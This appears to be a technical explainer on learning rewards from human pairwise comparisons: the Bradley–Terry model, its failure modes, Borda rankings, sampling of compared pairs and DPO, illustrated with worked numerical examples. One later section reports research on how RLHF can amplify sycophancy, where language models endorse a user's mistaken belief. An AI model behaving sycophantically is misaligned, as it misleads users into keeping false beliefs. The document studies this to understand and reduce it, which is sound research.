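# Learning rewards from human comparisons when the model of human choice is wrong

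## What does learning a reward from comparisons assume about people?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI systems towards goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula. People compare two outputs, such as two answers to a question or two short clips of a simulated robot, and choose the one they prefer. Developers fit a numerical score, the reward, to those choices, and then train the system to produce outputs that score highly. Comparing outputs requires little of people. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach behaviour that a person can recognise but not demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they trained a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback.

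Learning a reward from people's choices between outputs requires a choice model, which is an assumed rule that gives the probability of each answer to a comparison, given the person's reward function. RLHF mostly uses the rule that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, in which every option has a score and the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their scores. If people choose in some other way, the choice model is misspecified and the fitted reward may be wrong, though not always in ways that matter.

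### From comparisons to a trained system

The classic method for training language models on human comparisons comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. They started from GPT-3, a model that had learned only to continue text, and hired about 40 contractors. They first used supervised training to teach GPT-3 to imitate human-written answers to some 13,000 prompts. Then, for a set of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine candidate answers at a time. Each ranking supplied one comparison for every pair of answers, so ranking four answers gave 6 comparisons and ranking nine gave 36. Ouyang and colleagues fitted a reward model to these comparisons, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Finally, the system generated answers to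 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

That last step carries a penalty. Call the system in training the policy, π(y | x), meaning the probability that it produces answer y to prompt x. The objective is then to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference policy, usually the system as it stood after supervised training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers, so it grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The objective has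 an exact solution,

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Training multiplies the old probability of each answer by an exponential of its reward. If one answer scores β higher than another, its probability relative to the other's grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. The trained policy therefore depends on how far apart the scores are, as well as on their order.

Training recipes have grown since 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, used about a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, did most of its reinforcement learning on checkable problems and added preference-based reward models at the final stage. Training on checkable answers doesn't require a theory of human choice, but the theory still matters for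 everything else a developer wants from a model, such as a kind tone or a clear explanation.

### The Bradley–Terry model

For two answers y and y′ to the same prompt x, the Bradley–Terry model gives

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A link function is an increasing function that turns a difference in scores into a choice probability. Here it is the logistic function σ, which gives a probability of one half when the scores are equal.

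*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses one example throughout. A user asks who the South African president is. One language model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking for recent changes. The user prefers the second answer. If a reward model scores the two answers 0.5 and 2.0, the difference is 1.5, and the predicted probability of the user's choice is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), about 0.82, or odds of roughly 4.5 to 1.

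Fitting means choosing scores that make the observed choices probable. For a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the logistic loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

and training minimises its average over the data. In the example the loss is 0.20; had the user preferred the Zuma answer, it would have been 1.70. If the reward is a weighted sum of features of the answer, as Liu and colleagues point out, the whole exercise is a logistic regression on differences in features.

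Adding 10 to both scores does not change the formula's result. Comparisons therefore determine scores only up to an added constant, and for language models the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because people compare answers to the same prompt. A score of 3 on one question and 1 on another is no evidence that the first answer is better. This is harmless for training. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same optimal policy under the penalised objective. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that the human-written answers averaged zero.

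The scale of the scores is a subtler matter. People may be more or less erratic, and a common way to allow for this is an inverse temperature λ, a factor that multiplies score differences before the link function:

P(y beats y′) = σ(λ · [r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])

A higher λ makes choices less random. But if λ is the same for every person and every pair, λr is itself a reward function and fits the plain Bradley–Terry model exactly. The same data could come from people who choose consistently when reward differences are small or from people who choose erratically when they are large. In the penalised objective, doubling λ has the same effect on the policy as halving β. A developer who tunes β by its results therefore corrects for the unknown scale without learning it. Tuning β can't correct for a λ that varies from pair to pair.

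### Segments of behaviour

Christiano and colleagues did not work with text. Their contractors watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of an agent playing an Atari game or moving a simulated body, and the reward had to attach to single moments of behaviour. They scored each segment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it, and put the two sums into the Bradley–Terry formula:

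P(segment 1 beats segment 2) = σ(Σ r over segment 1 − Σ r over segment 2)

A contractor could also call the clips equally good, which counted as half a choice for each, or impossible to compare, which removed the pair from the data. *RENEW* (2026) still uses the same formula, including its treatment of ties, to repair an agent's learned model of its environment.

Summing rewards over a clip gives a good event the same weight whenever it happens. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and add that discounting later moments would have been equally reasonable. If two clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't affect the comparison. But the constant can affect the agent's later training if its actions determine how long an episode lasts. A positive constant then gives the agent an incentive to keep going, and a negative one gives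 it an incentive to stop.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model but keeps the choice model. Its derivation takes the exact solution of the penalised objective and solves for the reward, giving r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so P(y beats y′) is the logistic function of the difference between the β-scaled log-ratios for y and y′. Maximising the likelihood of the comparisons under this formula trains the policy directly. Because DPO still fits the Bradley–Terry model, any error in that model of choice also affects DPO.

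### The assumptions that can fail

Behind the formula stand several separate claims about people, and any of them can be false while the others hold.

The most basic assumption is that a single score can represent a person's preferences. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard theory, in which a reward function can do this if the preferences are complete (the person can rank any two options) and transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). In *Lecture 8* of his course, Lambert says annotators fall far short of the axioms of utility theory: their preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, can be circular when the options are complex, and combine many qualities into one number. The lecture is a teacher's summary and gives no rates, so it leaves open how often these failures are bad enough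 to matter.

When people compare segments of behaviour over time, learning a reward also assumes that they judge each segment by its partial return. They may judge it by something else, such as how good the decisions in it were. In the regret preference model, for example, people prefer the segment that departs less from optimal behaviour.

The link function is a further assumption, since a person can have consistent scores for the options and still not choose with logistic probabilities. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, and B beats C 75% of the time. Any model with one score per option and a strictly increasing link then requires A to beat C more than 75% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model requires exactly 90%, because odds multiply along the chain, so two steps at 3 to 1 give 9 to 1. The usual justification for the logistic link is a random utility model. As Zeng and colleagues describe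 it, on each occasion the person perceives the reward of each option plus a random disturbance, and picks the option with the larger total. If the disturbances are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, their difference follows the logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that Gaussian disturbances instead give the older model of Thurstone (1927), whose link is the cumulative normal curve. In the example, Thurstone's model gives A a 91% chance of beating C. That difference would be undetectable in ordinary data, and the choice between the two models is largely a matter of mathematical convenience.

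Other departures from the plain logistic link are larger. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps every choice probability at 95%. They reasoned that people slip at some constant rate however obvious the right answer is, whereas under the plain link the probability of a slip goes to zero as the score difference grows. If an option loses 5% of its comparisons with a rival through slips alone, its fitted lead under the plain link can never exceed about 2.9, however much better it really is.

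The formula also assumes that the amount of noise is the same in every comparison. Liu and colleagues review models that give each annotator a separate inverse temperature, and find even these restrictive, since an annotator may be much more reliable on some kinds of prompt than on others.

Finally, a single fit to pooled data treats all annotators as sharing one reward. Real differences between annotators are hard to tell apart from noise. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If we assume for simplicity that all pairs were equally hard, this could happen because everyone shared a reward and each person independently picked the better answer 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73). It could also happen because nobody made mistakes, but 84% of people preferred one answer and 16% the other. One label per pair cannot separate the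 two cases, though showing the same pair to the same person twice would help. The difference matters because more data will reveal a shared reward, but if people want different things, somebody has to decide whose reward the system should serve. Liu and colleagues regard this as the central statistical challenge, with the options being to estimate an average, a subgroup's reward, a personal one, or some robust aggregate.

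Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry model from disagreement between annotators alone. Each annotator chooses deterministically, according to the true score plus a personal bias, and all the randomness comes from which annotator gets the question. The derivation holds only if the biases are independent from one answer to the next. An annotator who likes short answers breaks that condition. Their bias is nearly the same for two short answers, so it mostly cancels when those are compared, but it has its full effect when a short answer is compared with a long one. The noise is therefore no longer equal across pairs.

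### Three measures of harm

How much a false assumption matters depends on what the reward is for, and the harm can be measured in three ways. Error in scores is the gap between learned and true score differences. Error in ranking is the share of pairs that the learned scores put in the wrong order. The loss in the trained policy is how much worse it does, by the true reward, than a policy trained the same way on the true reward.

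Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, connect the first two by noting that a pair stays in the right order as long as the error in its score difference is smaller than the true difference. The ranking can therefore be correct despite large errors if the true scores are far apart, but even a tiny error can reverse a pair whose scores are close.

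Neither measure determines what happens to the policy. For example, if three answers have true rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0, the reference policy picks each equally often, and β is 1, then training on the true rewards gives an average true reward of 1.82. If the learned scores are 1.9, 2 and 0, one pair in three is in the wrong order, but the average still rounds to 1.82. If the learned scores are 0.2, 0.1 and 0, every pair is in the right order, but the average falls to 1.37 because such small differences barely change the policy. A smaller β would recover much of that loss. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right, since its purpose is to identify good responses. That holds when a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, but training with the penalty also uses the sizes of the differences.

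Developers mostly measure ranking, by checking how often a reward model agrees with held-out human choices. Lambert calls this accuracy a proxy for a proxy, and the three-answer example supports this description.

### Wrong model or too little data

A reward model can also be inaccurate because it was trained on too little data. Liu and colleagues cite the standard result that, when the Bradley–Terry model is true, the error in the scores is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times the data halves the error. Reward modelling for language models usually has far fewer comparisons per item than other uses of the method. Sun and colleagues contrast it with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that estimated scores for 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison,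 so its score depends almost entirely on what the network has learned from similar answers.

More data reduces sampling error but does not correct a wrong model of choice, so learned scores can stabilise even when the model is wrong. Pukdee and colleagues show this in a simulation with 16 items. In one condition, choices followed the Bradley–Terry model. In the other, they altered the choice probabilities so that no set of scores could reproduce them, but kept the same best Bradley–Terry fit, meaning the scores that maximise the likelihood with unlimited data. The learned scores approached that fit about equally well in both conditions. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, their typical distance from it fell from 0.24 to 0.10 in the first condition and from 0.25 to 0.07 in the second. However, the average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage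 points where the model was true, and only from 10.2 to 6.6 where it was false.

Another source of error, which belongs under neither heading, is a network or policy too limited to express the right scores. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It (2025)* gives an example with three answers, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable parameter, so raising the first answer's log-probability relative to the third lowers the second's by the same amount. When 50 of the 60 comparisons were between the first and third answers, DPO raised the first answer's probability, which made the second answer, the best one, the least likely. The average reward fell below that of the untrained policy. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO increased the average reward.

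## What does a Bradley–Terry fit recover when people do not follow the model?

A Bradley–Terry fit produces scores even when people do not choose by scores. Suppose people compare three answers, each pair equally often. A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C 55% of the time. No scores can reproduce these rates under any strictly increasing link function, because A would need a higher score than B, so it would have to beat C more than 90% of the time.

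People could easily make such choices. C might be a copy of B with an invented statistic added. Readers who compare C with B notice the statistic and check it, but to readers who compare C with A, it just makes C look well supported.

### When scores can represent choices

Let p(y, y′) be the probability that people choose y over y′, with the prompt omitted from the notation. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds p(y, y′) / p(y′, y) equal exp(r(y)) / exp(r(y′)), where r(y) is the score of y. Pukdee and colleagues show that scores can represent the choices if and only if there is a positive number h(y) for each option such that the odds for every compared pair equal h(y) / h(y′). The score r(y) is then log h(y).

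The odds around any closed loop of comparisons must therefore multiply to 1, because each h appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator. In the example, the odds are 1.5 for A over B, 9 for B over C and 0.82 for C over A. Their product is about 11, so the choices are far from any that the model allows.

The condition applies only to pairs that people compare. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each answer appears in one comparison, so the comparisons form no loops. If every answer could have its own score, some set of scores would then match any choice probabilities. The model can still be wrong about the pairs that nobody compared.

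Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of generating data that guarantees the Bradley–Terry model holds. Suppose the winning answer in each comparison comes from one distribution, p₊, and the losing answer comes independently from another, p₋. The probability that y wins and y′ loses is then p₊(y) · p₋(y′), so the odds of y over y′ are p₊(y) / p₋(y) divided by p₊(y′) / p₋(y′). This is the Bradley–Terry model with score log[p₊(y) / p₋(y)]. For example, if y makes up 30% of winners and 10% of losers, while y′ makes up 10% of winners and 20% of losers, the odds of y over y′ are 0.3 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.1, or 6 to 1.

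A developer can arrange this independence by taking winners from a strong language model and losers from a weak one. The Bradley–Terry model is then correct by construction, but the score measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to give an answer, which is not necessarily what people value. If someone instead writes the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, the winner depends on the loser, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that Bradley–Terry may not fit such data.

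They suggest that developers could test for independence as a check on the model. Their theorem shows that independence implies that scores represent the choices, but the converse holds only in part. If scores represent the choices, some independent distribution has the same choice probabilities, but the actual data may follow a different distribution. For instance, if people always compare two different answers, the winner and loser can never be the same answer, so they are dependent. A failed test of independence is therefore weak evidence against the Bradley–Terry model.

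### What the loss measures

Let w(y, y′) be the comparison distribution, the share of comparisons that involve each pair, and let q(y, y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)) be the fitted choice probability. With unlimited data, the average logistic loss is

L = Σ w · [−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

where the sum runs over pairs, counting each pair once. Adding and subtracting the same expression with p inside the logarithms splits this into two parts:

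L = Σ w · H(p) + Σ w · KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p) / (1 − q)]

The first sum measures how random people's choices are and does not depend on the scores. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and fitted choice probabilities, averaged over the comparison distribution. It is zero when q equals p on every compared pair and positive otherwise. Minimising the loss therefore finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true ones by this measure, as Pukdee and colleagues prove. If some set of scores can represent the true probabilities, the fit recovers them on every pair that people compare. Otherwise, it trades off errors across pairs, giving more weight to pairs that are compared more often.

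In the three-answer example, the lowest possible loss is 0.620. The randomness of the choices accounts for 0.562 of this and the misfit for 0.058. A developer who sees only the total can't separate the two parts, because noisy people who followed the model might also produce a loss of 0.620.

The same argument applies to statistical models in general, and lecture notes from Stanford write the expected log-likelihood of such a model as a constant minus the divergence between the truth and the model. The classic treatment, White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982), shows that the maximum likelihood estimate under a wrong model still converges to a well-defined limit, though that limit may not equal the quantity the researcher wanted.

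White also showed that the standard significance tests become invalid, and he supplied versions that remain valid. Confidence intervals need the same caution, especially where people publish the scores themselves. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, note that Arena, the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, publishes confidence intervals around its scores. If voters don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, intervals calculated on the assumption that they do can be too narrow or too wide. Even correct intervals describe only the uncertainty about the best Bradley–Terry fit, not the gap between that fit and people's actual choices.

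### The condition at the optimum

The compromise has a simple form when every option can have its own score. Take one pair and let d = r(y) − r(y′). The derivative of log σ(d) is 1 − σ(d), so the derivative of the pair's loss with respect to d simplifies to q − p. Raising y's score changes d for every pair that includes y. At the best fit these effects must cancel, which gives, for every option y,

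Σ w(y, y′) · p(y, y′) = Σ w(y, y′) · q(y, y′)

with both sums over the other options y′. The left side is the option's actual wins, weighted by how often people compare each pair, and the right side is its predicted wins. If the options were football teams, the fit would give each team a score at which its expected number of wins over the season equalled its actual number. The match isn't exact for every choice model. In a fit of Thurstone's model, for instance, errors on different pairs receive different weights.

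In the example, suppose people compare each pair 100 times. A wins 60 times against B and 55 times against C, so the total wins are 115 for A, 130 for B and 55 for C. With C's score set to 0, the scores that predict these totals are about 0.86 for A and 1.08 for B. The fitted probabilities are then 45% for A over B, 75% for B over C and 70% for A over C. Each is about 15 percentage points from the truth, and the fit ranks B above A even though people chose A over B 60% of the time.

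For a given comparison distribution, the win totals are all that the fit takes from the choices. Very different patterns of choice can therefore lead to the same scores:

| Choices | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the Bradley–Terry model | 45% | 75% | 70% |
| The example | 60% | 90% | 55% |
| Majorities form a cycle | 67% | 97% | 48% |

In all three rows, A wins 115 comparisons, B wins 130 and C wins 55. From one row to the next, the chances of A over B, B over C and C over A all rise by the same amount, so each option gains as many wins against one rival as it loses against the other. In the last row, most people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, so no ranking agrees with the majority on every pair. Pukdee and colleagues built the false-model condition of their 16-item simulation by adding up to 20 such loops for each context. The loops left each item's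 total wins unchanged, so the best fit stayed the same while the error in the predicted probabilities persisted.

The condition also assumes that a best fit with finite scores exists. If an option never loses, raising its score always improves the fit, so the score grows without bound. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) gives the requirement that Ford established in 1957: for every split of the options into two groups, some member of the second group must beat some member of the first at least once. Reward-modelling data would fail this requirement if each answer had its own score, because an answer that wins its only comparison never loses. A common remedy is to add a penalty on the squared scores, which guarantees a single finite solution.

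### Borda scores and Condorcet winners

An option's Borda score is its average probability of winning against the other options. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when people compare all pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda scores.

With equal weights, w drops out of the condition at the optimum, so each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If option y has a higher fitted score than option z, the fit gives y a better chance than z against every third option, and a better than even chance against z itself. So y has more predicted wins, which means it also has more actual wins and a higher Borda score.

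Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the result still holds with the penalty on squared scores. With the penalty, an option's actual wins equal its predicted wins plus a multiple of its score. Both terms rise with the score, so options with more wins still score higher. Hays and colleagues prove a version for finite data, in which the fit ranks options by their raw number of wins. They warn that this may fail if some pairs are compared more often than others.

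The link function must also be strictly increasing for the argument to hold. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) allows the link to have flat stretches, where a higher score does not raise the chance of winning. It therefore recommends ranking options by predicted wins instead of scores.

In the example the Borda scores are 0.65 for B, 0.575 for A and 0.275 for C. B comes first even though A is the Condorcet winner, meaning it wins more than half the time against every other option. A developer who generated all three answers and kept the one with the highest reward would choose B, while 60% of people would rather have A. The majority order is A, then B, then C, so the reversal doesn't depend on circular preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that the fitted scores can contradict the order of average utility even when the majority agrees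 with that order on every pair.

B ranks first only because C is included. Without C, A would rank first, with 60% of the wins against B. Nobody would choose to deploy C, but the fit counts wins over C like any others, and B beats C by a wide margin while A beats it only narrowly. If C is B with a false statistic added, B leads because the flaw in C is easiest to notice beside B, which has nothing to do with whether B is better than A.

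Putting B first can be right. Voting theorists have long disagreed about whether an option that beats every rival narrowly should defeat one that beats some rivals by a lot, and a margin of 90% may reflect a real difference in quality. But the fit cannot distinguish a large difference in quality from a small one that is easy to see. When all pairs are compared equally often, the fit never ranks a Condorcet winner last, because the Borda scores of all options average one half and a Condorcet winner's score is above that.

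### When a network sets the scores

Reward models don't give each answer its own score. As Sun and colleagues point out, they must be able to score answers that nobody has compared yet. A neural network therefore computes the score from features of the text, and changing any one of its parameters changes the scores of many answers at once. The condition at the optimum becomes weaker. For each parameter θ,

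Σ [actual wins of y − predicted wins of y] · ∂r(y)/∂θ = 0

where the sum runs over all answers and wins are weighted as before. Predicted wins no longer have to be right for each answer, as long as the errors cancel in these weighted sums. For example, if the network can raise the scores of all answers with bullet points by the same amount, then at the best fit those answers win, as a group, as often as the model predicts. Within the group, some answers may have scores that are much too high and others scores that are much too low.

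With too few features, the fit can reverse a preference that everybody shares. Suppose the reward is a single weight times an answer's length. Answer D has length 0, E has length 1 and F has length 1.1. E and F each beat D 90% of the time, and everyone prefers E to F. If people compare all pairs equally often, the best weight is about 1.84, which scores E at 1.84 and F at 2.03, so F ranks above E. The weight is positive because the longer answer usually wins in comparisons with D. The comparison between E and F favors the shorter answer, but it has little influence on the weight because the two lengths are so close. If each answer had its own score instead, the fit would rank E first.

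In that example features were missing and no positive weight could put E above F, but the Bradley–Terry fit can also fail when the available features are sufficient. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that are weighted sums of features and shows that the fit, along with broad generalisations of it, fails basic requirements from voting theory. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two of them. Pareto optimality requires the learned reward to rank one option above another whenever every person does. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward to reproduce the majority's ranking whenever some available reward can. The fit can break both, even when a weighted sum of the same features would satisfy them. As in the example with lengths, the proof uses two nearly identical options with a unanimous preference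 between them, so their comparison barely affects the loss.

Free scores would fix only part of this. If people compare all pairs equally often and each person has a consistent ranking, a unanimous preference for y over z gives y the higher Borda score, so the fit ranks y above z. Even then, the fit can violate majority consistency, as it does for A, B and C.

A proof built on a specially chosen case doesn't show how often real reward models reverse a unanimous preference. Large networks have many more features than these examples do, and the more freely a network can adjust individual scores, the closer its fit should come to the Borda ranking when all pairs are compared equally often. In a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues with a continuous range of options, the learned scores agreed closely with the Borda scores, even where the Borda scores departed from average utility. But their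 theorem assumes that the scores can be chosen with complete freedom, and a simulation with options on a single line is only weak evidence about answers in ordinary language.

The choice of fitting method also matters when features are limited. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes how Ge and colleagues adapted a voting rule to obtain the guarantees that the Bradley–Terry fit lacks. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a practical algorithm for rewards that are weighted sums of features. On synthetic and real preference data, the algorithm's rankings violated the two requirements less often than those of a Bradley–Terry fit with the same kind of reward.

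## Does it matter which pairs people are asked to compare?

The link between fitted scores and Borda scores holds when people compare all pairs equally often, which developers rarely arrange. They mostly show people whatever answers some model generated, so common kinds of answer come up often and rare kinds hardly ever. How often each pair comes up affects only how precisely the data determine the scores if the Bradley–Terry model is true, but it changes the scores themselves if the model is false.

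### When the model is true

Suppose that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that they choose A over B 45% of the time and B over C 75%. The odds of A over C are then the product of the other two odds, so a developer can work out that people would choose A over C about 71% of the time without asking anyone to compare them. Since the best fit recovers the true probabilities on every compared pair, it doesn't matter how often each pair comes up, as long as the pairs connect all the options, directly or through others. If people compared only A with B and C with D, a developer couldn't learn from their choices how A and B rank against C and D.

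The choice of pairs does affect precision. Suppose a developer wants to know the score difference between A and C, which is 0.86, and can pay for 300 comparisons. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 0.18. With 150 of A–B and 150 of B–C, it rises to 0.25, because the estimate combines the errors in the A–B and B–C differences.

For reward models that compute scores from features, Pukdee and colleagues measure the quality of a comparison distribution by its connectivity:

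connectivity = min over f, g of E[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var(f − g)

Here f and g are any two reward functions that the network could express, and Δf is the score difference that f gives to a compared pair. The numerator averages over the comparison distribution, and the denominator takes the variance over the responses on which the developer will use the reward. When connectivity is near zero, two rewards can almost agree on every compared pair and still differ widely on those responses. Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error in score differences that is inversely proportional to connectivity. Whether an error of a given size reverses the ranking of a pair depends on the margin, which is the true score difference between the two options.

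Experiments on both factors used 16 synthetic items whose true scores came from a small neural network, with choices that followed the Bradley–Terry model. The margin experiment replaced the true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order. Networks trained on the evenly spaced scores ranked more pairs correctly, especially when data were scarce and the original scores were close. The connectivity experiment varied the losing answers from very poor to very good and adjusted the winners so that the true scores stayed the same. Both extremes gave low connectivity and poor accuracy, though high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. Choosing the losing answers to maximise connectivity improved accuracy only when the true scores were far apart. When they were close, the small margins limited accuracy.

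Pukdee and colleagues also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. They tested all the models on pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions and answers.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
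| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The first two datasets concentrate on safety, which may explain why they connect poorly to general instructions. SHP gave better accuracy than either despite smaller margins. But accuracy only loosely follows connectivity. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF and did slightly better. The four datasets also differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of connectivity. The test labels came from another reward model, so they follow a single set of scores. The experiment therefore can't show how the choice of pairs matters when human choices don't follow a single set of scores.

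### When the model is false

In the three-answer example from the previous section, whose choice rates no set of scores can reproduce, the fit to equal numbers of comparisons ranks B first, then A, then C. Leaving out one pair at a time gives these results:

| Pair left out | Fitted ranking | Prediction for the missing pair | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| B–C | A, C, B | B beats C 45% | 90% |
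| A–C | A, B, C | A beats C 93% | 55% |
| A–B | B, A, C | A beats B 12% | 60% |

Without the full loop, scores can match both of the remaining rates exactly, so in each reduced design all of the error falls on the pair that nobody compared. Further choices on the same two pairs would also agree with the predictions, so the usual check on held-out data would not detect the error.

Comparing a pair less often can change the ranking, even if the pair is never dropped entirely. Suppose people compare A–B and A–C equally often and B–C less often. B ranks first as long as people compare B–C more than 0.4 times as often as each of the other pairs. Below 0.4, A ranks first. Below one sixteenth, C also ranks above B, even though nine in ten people prefer B to C.

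In one common design, a developer draws both answers in each comparison independently from the same distribution. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO's implied reward then ranks each answer by its average chance of beating a random draw from that distribution. This average is a Borda score in which common opponents count for more. A reward model with free scores ranks the answers the same way. In the example, A ranks first if C makes up less than two ninths of the sampled answers, and B ranks first if C makes up more.

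Shirali and colleagues show that a small change in sampling can reverse the ranking of two responses. In their example, half the population assigns three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half assigns them 3, 9 and 4. Each person follows the Bradley–Terry model, but the population as a whole does not. If a developer samples the first two responses equally often, raising the third response's share from 2% to 4% changes which of the first two ranks higher. Such a small change is enough because the first two are nearly tied, with the first beating the second 49.8% of the time across the population.

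Shirali and colleagues also used real opinions, from 5,101 participants in a Pew Research Center survey who said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They estimated a reward for each answer option in each of three political groups and calculated the Borda scores. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability between options changed which one ranked first. Nobody in the survey compared the options in pairs, so this result comes from a simulation, but it suggests that the effect does not require unusual preferences.

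### A reversal between groups of responses

The choice of pairs can also affect which kind of behaviour a reward favours. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study language models' tendency to endorse a user's false belief. They prove that a small amount of training makes such agreement more common if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, this gap in average reward equals the average log-odds with which people choose agreeing responses over correcting ones. If the model is false, the reward gap and the average log-odds can have opposite signs.

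Their counterexample has four responses. W and X agree with the user, while Y and Z correct the user. The developer draws pairs from the untrained policy, which produces W 10% of the time, X 50%, Y 30% and Z 10%.

| Pair | First response wins | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| W–X | 49.1% | 16% |
| W–Y | 41.4% | 9% |
| W–Z | 12.6% | 3% |
| X–Y | 35.6% | 47% |
| X–Z | 98.0% | 16% |
| Y–Z | 5.6% | 9% |

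Averaged over the policy's responses, the log-odds favour the agreeing group by 0.32, but the fitted rewards favour the correcting group by 0.07. Almost half of the comparisons are between X and Y, and Y usually wins them. If people compared all six pairs equally often, X's near-certain wins over Z would count as much as its losses to Y, and Y's heavy losses to Z would count for more. The fitted rewards would then favour the agreeing group by about 0.30, averaged over the same policy's responses. Training would make agreement less common with the original mix of pairs and more common with the equal mix, even though people's preferences are the same in both cases.

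It is harder to say which fit is mistaken. Log-odds give great weight to near-certain wins, and X's 98% win rate against Z accounts for most of the lean towards agreement. But agreeing responses win only 48% of their comparisons with correcting ones, so by plain win rates people slightly prefer correction, as the first fit implies.

Shapira and colleagues also prove that the signs must match when the average log-odds exceed ε / [δ(1 − δ)]. The term ε is the average error in the fitted probabilities for comparisons between the groups, and all true and fitted probabilities for those comparisons lie between δ and 1 − δ. In the counterexample, ε is about 0.17 and δ is 0.02, so the average log-odds would have to exceed 8.8. The guarantee is weak whenever some choices are nearly unanimous, because δ is then close to 0.

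In another experiment, public reward models scored real responses to prompts that contained a user's mistaken belief. On roughly 30–40% of these prompts, responses that agreed with the belief scored higher on average than those that didn't. This shows that learned rewards can favor agreement, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of biased human choices from the effect of which pairs people saw.

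### Where the pairs come from

When pairs come from the current policy, each answer is compared with whatever the policy usually produces, and this changes with training. Suppose a policy starts by producing A, B and C equally often. The first fit ranks B highest. Penalised training on those scores, with β equal to 1, cuts C's share from 33% to 16%. That is below two ninths, so a second fit on pairs from the new policy ranks A highest.

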